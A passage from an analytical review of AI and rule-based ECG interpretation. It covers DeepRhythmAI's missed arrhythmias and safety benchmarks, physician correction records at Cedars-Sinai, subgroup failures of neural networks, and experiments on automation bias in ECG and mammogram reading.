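The true share is probably below 80%, because noise and faint P waves make an arrhythmia harder for anyone to find. ECG technicians also curated the data used to train DeepRhythmAI, so it may have learned to miss some of the same arrhythmias they do.

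Atrial flutter may be hard for both cardiologists and software to identify. In Fernstad and colleagues' study, cardiologists disagreed far more often about flutter than about fibrillation on single-lead recordings. In *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, a different network reading data from a chest strap classified 10.2 of 24 hours of flutter as neither flutter nor fibrillation. It made that mistake for only 2.6 of 199 hours of fibrillation. Johnson and colleagues do not report results for flutter separately.

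Full readings of a random sample of recordings that both methods had cleared would have replaced these assumptions with an estimate.

### The benchmarks for safety

Johnson and colleagues call AI-only analysis safe partly because DeepRhythmAI's average negative predictive value of 99.9% exceeded a benchmark of 99%, and its average positive predictive value of 71.3% exceeded a benchmark of 70%. They took both benchmarks from guidelines on using a single troponin test to rule out serious heart problems.

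The first benchmark is too easy for rare arrhythmias. A program that never reported a ventricular tachycardia would have reached 99.3%. The technicians missed nearly half of the third-degree heart blocks and still reached 99.6%.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that negative predictive value would change in a population where arrhythmias were more or less common. For atrial fibrillation, which about 12.5% of their patients had, the change would be small. At a prevalence of 40%, the negative predictive value would still be 99.4% if DeepRhythmAI's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. False alarms would be the bigger problem in a screening programme. If only 2% of participants had atrial fibrillation, about 39% of the alarms for it would be correct, compared with 82.3% in the study.

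DeepRhythmAI narrowly passed the second benchmark, and the 95% confidence interval of 68.5% to 73.9% includes values that would fail. The average pools all the alarms, so common arrhythmias affect it most. Atrial fibrillation accounts for more than half of the correct alarms. If each of the five arrhythmias counted equally, the average would be 59.4%. Asystole, third-degree heart block and ventricular tachycardia, the three that most often need urgent attention, all fall below 70%.

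Physicians in the Swedish study of automated reports often left false alarms uncorrected. This weakens the blog post's argument that false alarms are generally not dangerous because the cardiologist who receives the report can correct them. DRAI MARTINI did not test whether physicians make these corrections. Its panels of three spent hours labelling beat by beat, while a physician in a clinic would usually work alone and review the selected episodes much faster.

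A second program could remove some false alarms before the physician sees them. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* tested such a filter on 1,256 episodes that an implanted monitor had reported as atrial fibrillation. The filter kept all 1,004 true episodes and removed 183 of the 252 false ones. A filter for ventricular tachycardia would be harder to test because the arrhythmia is rare, and researchers would need many true episodes to show that the filter seldom discarded one.

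### Other recorders and patient outcomes

All the recordings came from one device, Medicalgorithmics' PocketECG, which records leads II and III. Johnson and colleagues caution that DeepRhythmAI may perform differently on other signals, and note that single-lead recorders are becoming more common.

In May 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a version of DeepRhythmAI for single-lead recordings, including those from chest patches. Medicalgorithmics had tested it against technical standards and on its own database. The clearance describes the results as advisory, for qualified professionals to "review and confirm", and rules out use in alarm devices. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025) reproduces the December clearance of a newer version with the same restrictions. In both clearances, Medicalgorithmics describes connecting DeepRhythmAI to display software used by ECG technicians. The wording does not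 specify whether anyone must look at the signal that DeepRhythmAI has not flagged.

No independent group appears to have repeated DRAI MARTINI on other patients or devices. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, published in August 2026, reports that independent prospective validation in diverse populations is also limited for an older network trained on 91,232 ambulatory recordings. That network scored higher than the average cardiologist on its developers' own test set.

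DRAI MARTINI also did not measure patient outcomes. The patients' doctors had acted on the technicians' reports years earlier, and nobody treated a patient based on DeepRhythmAI's findings. Johnson and colleagues write only that AI analysis could improve outcomes. They cite evidence that some people with short, silent episodes of atrial fibrillation may benefit from anticoagulants, but finding more of these episodes will also expose more people to the drugs' risk of bleeding.

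### Oversight of the signal nobody sees

If DeepRhythmAI replaced the technicians, physicians would work under selective review, as in SAFER, so they could correct false alarms but not misses. According to the blog post, missed arrhythmias "may never be discovered".

*AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* describes a heart attack network in southern China where software detected 98.15% of STEMIs. Technicians and cardiologists caught the remaining 1.85% because they also reviewed the traces the software had cleared.

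Some clinics already don't see every episode that their patients' heart monitors detect. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* compared implanted monitors at 140 American clinics. One of the monitors uses software that hides episodes of suspected atrial fibrillation or pauses when it judges them to be false. The study mainly measured unnecessary alerts, workload and staffing costs, none of which would show whether the software had hidden a real arrhythmia.

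A service could keep some of the technicians' targeted checks, such as looking at the signal whenever a patient reports symptoms. This check would take little time but would miss arrhythmias that cause no symptoms. To estimate how many arrhythmias the software misses overall, the service would need to audit a random sample of the recordings the software clears.

The auditors would have to read whole recordings. If a patient has a single 30-second episode in 14 days, a randomly chosen hour has about a one in 336 chance of containing it. Technicians could do the first reading without seeing the software's results, and a panel of cardiologists could confirm their findings. The service should mix in recordings with known arrhythmias, so that the auditors don't expect every recording to be normal and the service can measure how many arrhythmias they miss.

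If an audit of 1,000 cleared recordings found three with a missed critical arrhythmia, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. That would be precise enough to show that the software misses far fewer than the technicians' 44 per 1,000, but not to tell an excellent result from a mediocre one. Finding 15 in 5,000 would narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 4.9 per 1,000.

The service can make better use of the auditors' time by sampling difficult recordings more heavily. Suppose it clears 10,000 recordings, of which 1,000 are difficult because they are noisy or contain events that the software almost flagged. It audits 500 of these and 500 of the 9,000 ordinary recordings, so each audited difficult recording represents two recordings and each audited ordinary one represents 18. If the auditors find five misses in the difficult group and one in the ordinary group, the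 estimated total is 5 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 28 misses, or 2.8 per 1,000 recordings. The single miss in the ordinary group accounts for 18 of the 28, so the service could not safely audit only the difficult recordings.

The estimate must also allow for the auditors' mistakes. If they find 80% of the known arrhythmias mixed into the sample, the 28 misses should be raised to 35. Even this may be too low, because the arrhythmias the software missed may be harder to see than the planted ones. It would cost less to run a different program on every cleared recording and have technicians check only where the two programs disagree, but, as in DRAI MARTINI, arrhythmias missed by both would not be counted. The service would also need a new audit after a major software update or a change of recorder, since either could alter the miss rate.

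## Records of the corrections physicians make, and where errors cluster

When physicians over-read an ECG, the hospital can store both the automated report and the physician's final version. Comparing the two shows which of the software's statements physicians reject in everyday work, over many years and on ordinary patients. The comparison takes little extra work because nobody has to read the ECGs again.

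### Reports before and after review at Cedars-Sinai

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compares 159,630 automated reports on 12-lead ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles with the same reports after physician review. A rule-based program, GE HealthCare's Marquette 12SL, wrote the automated reports. The 104 physicians who reviewed them changed 49,889, or 31.3%.

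The rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the fall, since physicians changed fewer of the reports from newer versions. The figures for the years in between show that this cannot be the whole explanation:

| Period | ECGs | Reports changed | Read by version 22 | Read by version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |
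| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

The rate at which physicians changed the computer's reports fell by more than half from 2015 to 2020, although version 22 read most of the ECGs throughout that period. Version 23 was also in use by 2019–20, but it does not seem to explain the whole drop, because even if physicians had changed none of its reports, they would have changed only 25.4% of the others. Different physicians or new reporting habits probably contributed. Chiu and colleagues could not adjust for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice.

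Correction rates show no clear pattern by physicians' experience either. Physicians less than 15 years past graduation changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues describe this as a rising trend, despite the much lower rate in the most experienced group than in the 16-to-23-year group, and suggest that experience brings closer scrutiny or more confidence in overruling the software. Eight physicians read half the ECGs in the study, so one person's habits could noticeably shift a group's rate.

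### Corrections by finding

Chiu and colleagues searched both versions of each changed report for 69 terms, which they sorted into nine groups. In the table, a report that contains two terms from the same group counts twice.

| Group of terms | In automated reports | Deleted | Added | In final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 25,363 | 1,245 (4.9%) | 1,619 | 25,737 |
| Measurements and patterns | 18,199 | 3,979 (21.9%) | 4,721 | 18,941 |
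| Abnormal rhythms | 17,555 | 4,971 (28.3%) | 6,589 | 19,173 |
| Premature beats | 7,181 | 2,522 (35.1%) | 1,158 | 5,817 |
| Conduction disorders | 16,230 | 3,972 (24.5%) | 2,183 | 14,441 |
| Ischaemia | 18,499 | 7,290 (39.4%) | 869 | 12,078 |
| Enlarged chambers | 8,748 | 1,696 (19.4%) | 1,446 | 8,498 |
| Pacemaker | 1,133 | 659 (58.2%) | 2,195 | 2,669 |
| Specific diseases | 1,813 | 682 (37.6%) | 69 | 1,200 |

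The percentages cover only the 49,889 reports that physicians changed. Physicians accepted every term in the other reports, so they rejected fewer than 58.2% of all the program's pacemaker terms and fewer than 39.4% of its ischaemia terms.

The ischaemia terms cover a shortage of blood to the heart muscle and signs of past heart attacks. Physicians deleted more than eight of these terms for each one they added. They removed "inferior infarct", a heart attack in the lower wall, from 32.0% of the changed reports that contained it, and "anterior infarct", in the front wall, from 44.6%.

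The program's main fault with pacemakers was failing to mention them, rather than raising false alarms. Physicians deleted a high share of its pacemaker terms, but they added more than three times as many as they deleted. The number of reports naming an "electronic ventricular pacemaker" rose from 446 to 2,036. Some deletions may also have changed the name and not the diagnosis. Physicians removed "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" from 116 reports, 92.1% of those that contained it, and may have replaced it with the simpler pacemaker term. The eight busiest readers deleted 76.0% of pacemaker terms and the other physicians 51.3%, which suggests that personal preference also played a part.

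Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term, in 2,565 reports. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can lead to dangerous rhythms. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program may set its threshold too high, measure the interval wrongly, or suppress the statement when it finds other abnormalities.

### Limits of correction records

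Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change, so rewording a correct report counted the same as adding a missed heart attack. An unchanged report may also be wrong. In the Swedish study of atrial fibrillation and flutter, physicians corrected only about 60% of the wrong reports, possibly in part because of automation bias.

Errors that physicians miss lower the change rate, while rewording correct reports raises it. Suppose physicians correct 60% of wrong reports. If 250 of 1,000 reports are wrong, physicians correct 150, and if they also reword 160 correct reports, they change 31% in total. They would also change 31% if 400 reports were wrong, and they corrected 240 and reworded 70 correct ones. The Cedars-Sinai rate is thus compatible with very different error rates.

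The falling rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Physicians who come to trust a program, or who have less time, will change fewer reports even if the program makes as many mistakes as before.

The analysis included only 159,630 of the 769,088 ECGs recorded at the hospital between 2011 and 2023. Chiu and colleagues excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and those from physicians who changed more than 95% of the reports they read. They also kept only a random 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest readers. The 31.3% rate therefore gives these eight less weight than they had in practice, and the hospital's overall rate may have been different.

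### A blind re-reading of 526 ECGs

Having experts read each ECG without seeing the automated report avoids some of these problems. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, did this for 526 Polish adults with heart complaints. Specially trained medical students read the ECGs first. Two cardiologists then independently checked the students' readings and settled disagreements by consensus.

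Kraik and colleagues report that the program misread about 39% of the ECGs, based on a count of 208 wrong and 319 right, which adds up to one more than the number of patients. They also give the number of misread ECGs as 193, which would be 37%. Of these 193, for which they specified the type of error, 112 had a missed finding and 111 had a false one, so 30 had both.

| Finding | Falsely reported | Missed |
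|---|---|---|
| Ischaemia | 31 | 43 |
| Conduction faults | 42 | 28 |
| Rhythm faults | 41 | 33 |
| Enlarged chambers | 4 | 18 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |

Kraik and colleagues express these counts as percentages of the 193, which makes the errors look more common than they were. The 31 false reports of ischaemia are 16% of the 193 but only 6% of all 526 patients.

In Poland the program missed ischaemia more often than it falsely reported it, while at Cedars-Sinai physicians deleted far more statements from the program's reports than they added. The two hospitals used different programs and saw different patients, which may explain the contrast. Another possible reason is that a physician reviewing a report sees every false statement in it but has to notice a missed finding unprompted, in which case correction records understate misses.

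The program misread 46.4% of ECGs from people aged 60 or over, compared with 31.7% from younger people. At Cedars-Sinai, however, patients whose reports physicians changed were slightly younger, averaging 59 years against 62 for the others. The rate at which physicians change reports can evidently follow a different pattern from the error rate, although differences between the hospitals may also play a part.

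Body mass was associated with the type of error but not with the overall error rate. Patients with a false report of ischaemia had a higher average body mass index (29.8) than patients with other errors (27.0). This finding is tentative, because it rests on 31 patients and Kraik and colleagues tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of tests. The program misread slightly fewer ECGs from obese people (36.2%) than from people of normal weight (41.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

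In one example, a rule-based program misread the ECG of a 69-year-old man with a pacemaker. The pacemaker was triggering his ventricles, which produces wide QRS complexes. The program reported a left bundle branch block, which also widens QRS complexes, and a suspected abnormal atrial rhythm.

### Neural networks with pacemakers and conduction faults

Chiu and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated reports needed fewer major edits than those from 12SL. The lower number of edits doesn't show whether the remaining errors fall in the same places.

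Neural networks seem to be much better at recognising a pacemaker. The networks that Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained on 77 diagnoses ranked an ECG with ventricular pacing above one without it more than 95% of the time. But a pacemaker can still cause errors when a network is meant to detect something else. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* tested a network that detects low ejection fraction. The network's specificity was 78.3% overall, 41.1% in recordings from people with pacemakers and 28.2% in those from people with left bundle branch block.

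Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, found the same weakness in another network that detects low ejection fraction. They tested it on 52,787 patients at a Korean hospital that had supplied none of its training data. Specificity was 84.7% overall but 57.8% in patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter and 21.9% in those with left bundle branch block.

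Both conditions are more common in people with weak hearts, so a network can learn to treat them as signs of weak pumping. In the Korean test, 39.8% of patients with left bundle branch block had low ejection fraction, compared with 4.9% of all patients. Among patients with the block who triggered an alarm, the share rose only to 45.6%, so the alarm added little to what a physician could infer from the block alone.

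Ischaemia also remains difficult. Two networks built by Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues ranked ECGs for heart attack and ischaemia correctly 98% of the time at their home hospital but only about 87% of the time on public collections from elsewhere, while their average over all diagnoses stayed at 98%.

### Flutter, noise and rare diagnoses

Atrial flutter is a source of error, and experts themselves often disagree on it. *RT-AFNet* describes a network that labelled 84% of flutter segments as atrial fibrillation. The network had only two categories, fibrillation and everything else, and was not trained to recognise flutter. This mistake may do little harm when a physician is deciding whether to prescribe anticoagulants, because guidelines recommend the same approach for both rhythms.

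Classifying flutter as neither flutter nor fibrillation is more serious, because the patient may then go untreated. The chest-strap network in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* often did this. Its sensitivity for flutter was 55.8%, though this figure is imprecise because only 17 patients had flutter. Its sensitivity for flutter and fibrillation together was higher, at 91.9%, because fibrillation made up about nine-tenths of the combined hours. The network had trained only on recordings with several leads, and its developers copied the strap's single lead into all three inputs, so it may have lacked the lead in which flutter was easiest to see.

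A physician judged 24.5 hours of the chest-strap signal too noisy to read, and the network labeled 21.6 of those hours as noise. It also rejected as noise about 10 hours that the physician could read. These included 4.9 hours of fibrillation, nearly twice as much fibrillation as the network mislabeled as another rhythm.

Counting such rejections as errors can change a test's result considerably. In the American test of software for low ejection fraction, Carter and colleagues excluded 2,040 of 16,000 ECGs because they failed the quality checks. Counting them all as wrong answers would lower sensitivity from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. This calculation is too harsh if staff can record another ECG, but it reflects how many patients would get no usable result from the first one.

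Rule-based programs both miss and overdiagnose the Wolff–Parkinson–White (WPW) pattern, in which an extra pathway lets the electrical impulse reach the ventricles early. *Asymptomatic WPW Pattern Detected by School ECG Screening* examined confirmed cases in children, and none of the available automated statements included the pattern. Some reported a heart attack or a conduction fault instead. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians deleted "WPW pattern" from 22 of about 26 changed reports that contained it.

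Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues' networks handled this pattern well, but results varied for rarer conditions such as Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder that can cause fatal rhythms. A test with few examples of such a disease can't show whether poor results come from the network or from chance.

Networks can also miss common findings in people with an uncommon disease. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tested an AI tool on 681 people with a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The tool gave 82.2% of them no abnormal diagnosis, but manual reading found inverted T waves in 74%. Manual reading also found atrial fibrillation in 24.8%, while the tool reported it in 4.3%.

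### Age, sex, ethnicity and recording device

Age affects the accuracy of neural networks as well as rule-based programs. The Korean network's specificity was 87.4% in patients up to age 70 and 79.7% in older patients, while its sensitivity was almost the same in both groups. The stethoscope network's specificity was 70.7% in patients over 70, compared with 78.3% overall. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports a specificity of 78% in children under 10 and 85% in people over 90, compared with more than 90% at ages in between.

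*Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) attributes weaker results in older people to conduction delays and atrial fibrillation, which become more common with age and obscure subtler signs. It describes results declining steadily with age for most diagnoses. However, its scores for weak pumping, an enlarged left ventricle and fluid around the heart were higher in people aged 50 to 64 than in those under 50, so any decline in these began later.

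Software can fail to classify children's ECGs correctly even when the signal is good. *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics* describes a study in which the Apple Watch's algorithm correctly classified only about half of children's normal rhythms and called up to 38% inconclusive. Physicians who read children's watch ECGs by eye reached the same diagnoses as from 12-lead ECGs.

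Differences between the sexes are usually smaller. The Korean network's specificity was 83.1% in men and 86.4% in women. The gap was wider for the stethoscope network, whose specificity was about 74% in men and 82% in women.

The evidence on ethnicity is mixed and varies by task. *Advances in Electrocardiogram-Based Artificial Intelligence Reveal Multisystem Biomarkers* cites one network that predicted future heart failure less well in younger Black patients and another that detected low ejection fraction equally well across races. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction* also found that detection of weak pumping remained accurate despite demographic imbalances in the training data.

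Choosing a model because it has a smaller gap between racial groups can mean less accurate predictions for patients in every group. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) compared three networks that predict heart failure. The most accurate one had a racial gap of 0.050 in its score, against 0.028 for a pretrained network, but it outperformed the pretrained network in all three racial groups.

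Recording equipment matters less if developers prepare the signal properly. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues warn that interference and drift at a new site can reduce a network's correct rankings from 99% to 74%. On ECGs from the UK Biobank, a large British research collection, filtering and rescaling the signals raised correct rankings from 81% to 99%. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* lists several networks that developers built on ECGs from GE's system and tested successfully on ECGs from another supplier's system, but it calls for more research on wearable devices.

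### Weak groups behind a good average

The Korean results show how little a small group affects an average. The network correctly cleared about 42,540 of the 50,224 patients without low ejection fraction, an overall specificity of 84.7%. Only 333 of the 50,224 had left bundle branch block, and the network cleared 73 of those. If it had wrongly flagged all 333, overall specificity would have fallen only to 84.6%.

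Atrial fibrillation and flutter are common enough to create a large workload. Patients with either rhythm made up 9% of the Korean group but accounted for a quarter of the false alarms (about 1,900 of 7,700). A clinic with many such patients would get far more false alarms than expected from the overall specificity.

Reporting results for each group can miss the problem, depending on the measure. Among patients with left bundle branch block, the network still ranked a patient with low ejection fraction above one without it 86% of the time. It gave nearly everyone in the group a high score, which hardly affected their order but put most of them above the threshold. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold clinicians will use.

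Averages over many diagnoses can hide failures. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by less than 10 percentage points between age and sex groups, but they pooled all 77 diagnoses, so the difference could be small even if the networks missed a rare disease much more often in women.

Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, tested three networks on 43 professional footballers, whose hearts had adapted to training. Average sensitivity, with each diagnosis weighted equally, fell from 81–89% on general clinical ECGs to 36–57% on the players' ECGs. None of the networks found any of the 18 cases labelled "bundle branch block" or the 17 labelled "bradycardia", a slow heartbeat.

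Some of these failures probably come from overlapping labels, since the same networks detected 16 or 17 of the 18 cases of "sinus bradycardia", a more specific label for a slow heartbeat. The missed cases of right bundle branch block are harder to explain this way, because two of the networks detected only five of 20 cases and the third detected ten.

Lee and colleagues tried to correct the high scores by giving their network each patient's earlier scores and ultrasound results. In follow-up ECGs from patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter, specificity rose from 51.8% to 90.0%, but sensitivity fell from 93.6% to 78.6%. False alarms dropped from about 1,280 to 270, while missed cases of weak hearts rose from 33 to 110. Part of the gain in specificity came from the corrected network ranking these patients better, and the rest came from a stricter cutoff. A hospital would have to weigh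 the fewer false alarms against the additional missed cases.

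## Experiments on how clinicians respond to right and wrong machine advice

A physician may sign a wrong automated ECG report because of automation bias or because they could not read the ECG themselves, and it is impossible to tell which from hospital records. Experimenters can separate the two causes by giving readers the same ECGs with and without advice, and by deliberately including errors in some of the advice.

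### Accuracy without advice

Many clinicians misread ECGs even when no software influences them. The systematic review *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (2020) covered 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. NEJM Journal Watch gives the pooled accuracy as 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows (doctors training in the specialty). Training improved accuracy, but the median afterwards was only 67%.

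Accuracy in the tests behind these averages ranged from 4% to 95%, according to *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* notes that most tests had only about ten questions, researchers put together their own sets of ECGs, and the "correct" answer usually came from expert consensus. The ranking by level of training is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

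A physician who is right 69% of the time will leave some wrong reports uncorrected even without any bias towards the machine. In the Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, nobody knows how many of the uncorrected errors the physicians would have made without seeing the machine's report.

### Measuring help and harm separately

To isolate automation bias, an experiment has to measure accuracy on comparable ECGs with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The rise from no advice to correct advice is the help. The fall from no advice to wrong advice is the harm. If the software is right on a share *p* of ECGs, the average change in accuracy is

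*p* × help − (1 − *p*) × harm

If correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by 30, and the software is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises by 15 points (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30). A study that reported only this average would correctly show that the software helps, but it would not reveal the strong automation bias.

Readers may also remember an ECG from an earlier round. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving weeks between rounds and having half the readers start with advice and half without.

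### 9,000 readings by 30 fellows

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* reports an experiment that Novotny, Bond and colleagues ran at a Czech university hospital. Fifteen cardiology fellows and 15 fellows in other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no advice. In another they saw a single proposed diagnosis for each ECG, which they could confirm or replace with their own. The researchers deliberately made this proposal wrong for half the ECGs. In the last round the fellows chose from four proposals, one of them correct. The unaided round came first for half the fellows and second for the rest.

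Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the right diagnoses beforehand. After each reading, the fellows rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The table gives the odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) as a multiple of the odds when the machine's proposal was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for cardiology fellows and the second is for the others.

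| Advice | Odds of a correct reading | Accepted the proposal | Confidence when right | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong proposal | 1 | 30.7% / 42.3% | 7.76 / 7.05 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| None | 1.40 | – | 7.95 / 6.96 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Four proposals | 4.43 | – | – | 0.23 / 0.18 |
| One correct proposal | 10.87 | 89.6% / 87.5% | 8.40 / 7.47 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

For a reader who is right 56% of the time when working alone (the pooled figure for residents), these odds would mean an accuracy of about 91% with a correct proposal and 48% with a wrong one. A correct proposal would raise accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one would lower it by 8, so software that was right only one time in five would raise this reader's average accuracy. The conversion is approximate because the odds come from a statistical model that also adjusts for specialty, experience and confidence.

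*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), a later analysis of the same readings, reports more alarming drops in accuracy after a wrong proposal, of 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others. Those drops are probably measured from accuracy with a correct proposal, because an odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a drop of at most 29% from unaided accuracy. Much of the reported drop therefore comes from losing good advice, and only the rest is harm from bad advice.

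The harm could still be larger in a clinic. The fellows had good reason to become suspicious because they saw a wrong proposal on half of the ECGs, whereas software that is right nine times in ten gives its users much less reason. The fellows also had unlimited time. On the other hand, they knew nothing about the patients, and in a clinic a patient's history that contradicts the report might prompt the clinician to look again.

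An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Novotny and colleagues had two cardiologists pick out "dangerously incorrect" readings, meaning ones likely to leave a patient without needed treatment or lead to unnecessary treatment. In one of their examples, an ECG shows both a heart attack and a right bundle branch block, and the reader reports only the block. A few such errors could outweigh many small gains elsewhere.

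The fellows' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in every round, and a worse one when the proposal was wrong. *Automation bias in medicine* describes models that used confidence, age, experience and specialty to predict whether a reading was right. The best model was correct 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital therefore cannot rely on readers' doubts to identify the over-reads that need a second check.

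Novotny and colleagues recommend showing several diagnoses instead of one, because a single proposal tends to fix the reader's attention on it. Their evidence is weaker than the odds suggest, because the round with four proposals always came last, when the fellows were seeing each ECG for the third time. The list also always contained the right answer, so guessing would have scored 25%, and picking a diagnosis from a list is easier than writing one unaided. Even taking the odds at face value, the reader in the example would score 80% with four proposals, and would do better with a single proposal whenever the software was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

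### Practice and help among 892 professionals

A much larger study measured only the average effect of computer reports. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues had 892 people read 30 ECGs with a short clinical statement, then read the same ECGs in a new order with a computer report added. Accuracy rose by 15.1%, and readers took 52 seconds less per ECG. Confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

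Everyone read without the reports first, so some of the gain may be practice. In a later trial by largely the same team, *EDUCATE* (2024), the control group took an ECG test twice, four months apart, with no teaching in between, and improved by 0.8% (95% confidence interval −1.2% to 2.8%). Even if practice had added 2.8%, the top of that range, in the earlier study, the reports would still account for a gain of more than 12%.

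Four months is long enough to forget most ECGs, though, and people who see the same traces again sooner may remember more. The shorter reading time is especially hard to attribute to the reports, since people will probably read an ECG faster the second time. Kashou and colleagues could have settled the question by giving half the participants the reports in the first round.

The gains were largest among the least trained:

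| Group | Participants | Gain in accuracy with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 137 | 19.9% |
| Advanced practice providers | 56 | 17.1% |
| Nurses | 82 | 16.2% |
| Allied health professionals | 191 | 15.0% |
| Resident physicians | 259 | 14.4% |
| Primary care physicians | 44 | 12.9% |
| Cardiology fellows | 123 | 10.9% |

One would expect this if the reports supplied knowledge that readers lacked. The same readers are also the least able to recognise a wrong report. In the Czech experiment, fellows outside cardiology accepted wrong proposals more often than cardiology fellows did, but with 15 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

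The two studies are compatible. Most clinicians read ECGs more accurately with a computer report, but less accurately when the report is wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias can be far stronger than in the Czech experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied how radiologists responded to suggestions from a supposed AI system. The 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with a mix of right and wrong suggestions, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% among radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average.

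These figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the difference reflects both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Even so, when the system was wrong, inexperienced readers were also wrong about four times out of five (19.8% accuracy).

The task may explain part of the difference from the ECG results. The radiologists were assigning BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, and a reader torn between two may reasonably follow the software's advice. Many ECG diagnoses have a feature the reader can check, but low ejection fraction does not, so the mammogram result may be a better guide to how clinicians would respond to AI advice about it.

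A second mammogram experiment suggests that advice also changes where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A 12-lead ECG fits on one page, so a reader will at least see all of it. A two-week recording is more like a mammogram, because the reader has to search for the abnormality and may stop early if the software has found nothing.

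Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes this kind of evidence as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear weaknesses. The review concludes that relying on AI can impair clinicians' performance, but that nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is. For ECGs, the finding that AI advice can impair performance seems well supported, because the Czech experiment compared the same readers with and without advice, but the size of the effect in everyday practice remains unknown.

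It may also change as software improves. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a cardiology editorial, argues that more accurate systems could increase automation bias because people come to rely on them. Fewer errors might still reach patients. If software errs on 100 of 1,000 ECGs and physicians correct 60 of the errors, 40 remain. If better software errs on 20 and physicians correct only four, 16 remain. But physicians would then be correcting 20% of errors instead of 60%, and patients with an unusual condition that the software handles badly would lose most of their protection.

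### When clinicians disagree with the software

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Cardiologists helped by the EchoNext network found fewer structural heart problems than the network did alone. Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial of GPT-4, a large language model (software that generates text), on written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

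Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, studied disagreement between cardiologists and AI in routine care. They used data on 854 patients from PROTEUS, a randomised trial of EchoGo Pro. This software reads stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under exertion, and classifies the risk of severe coronary artery disease as high or low. Its result matched the cardiologist's in 512 patients (60%).

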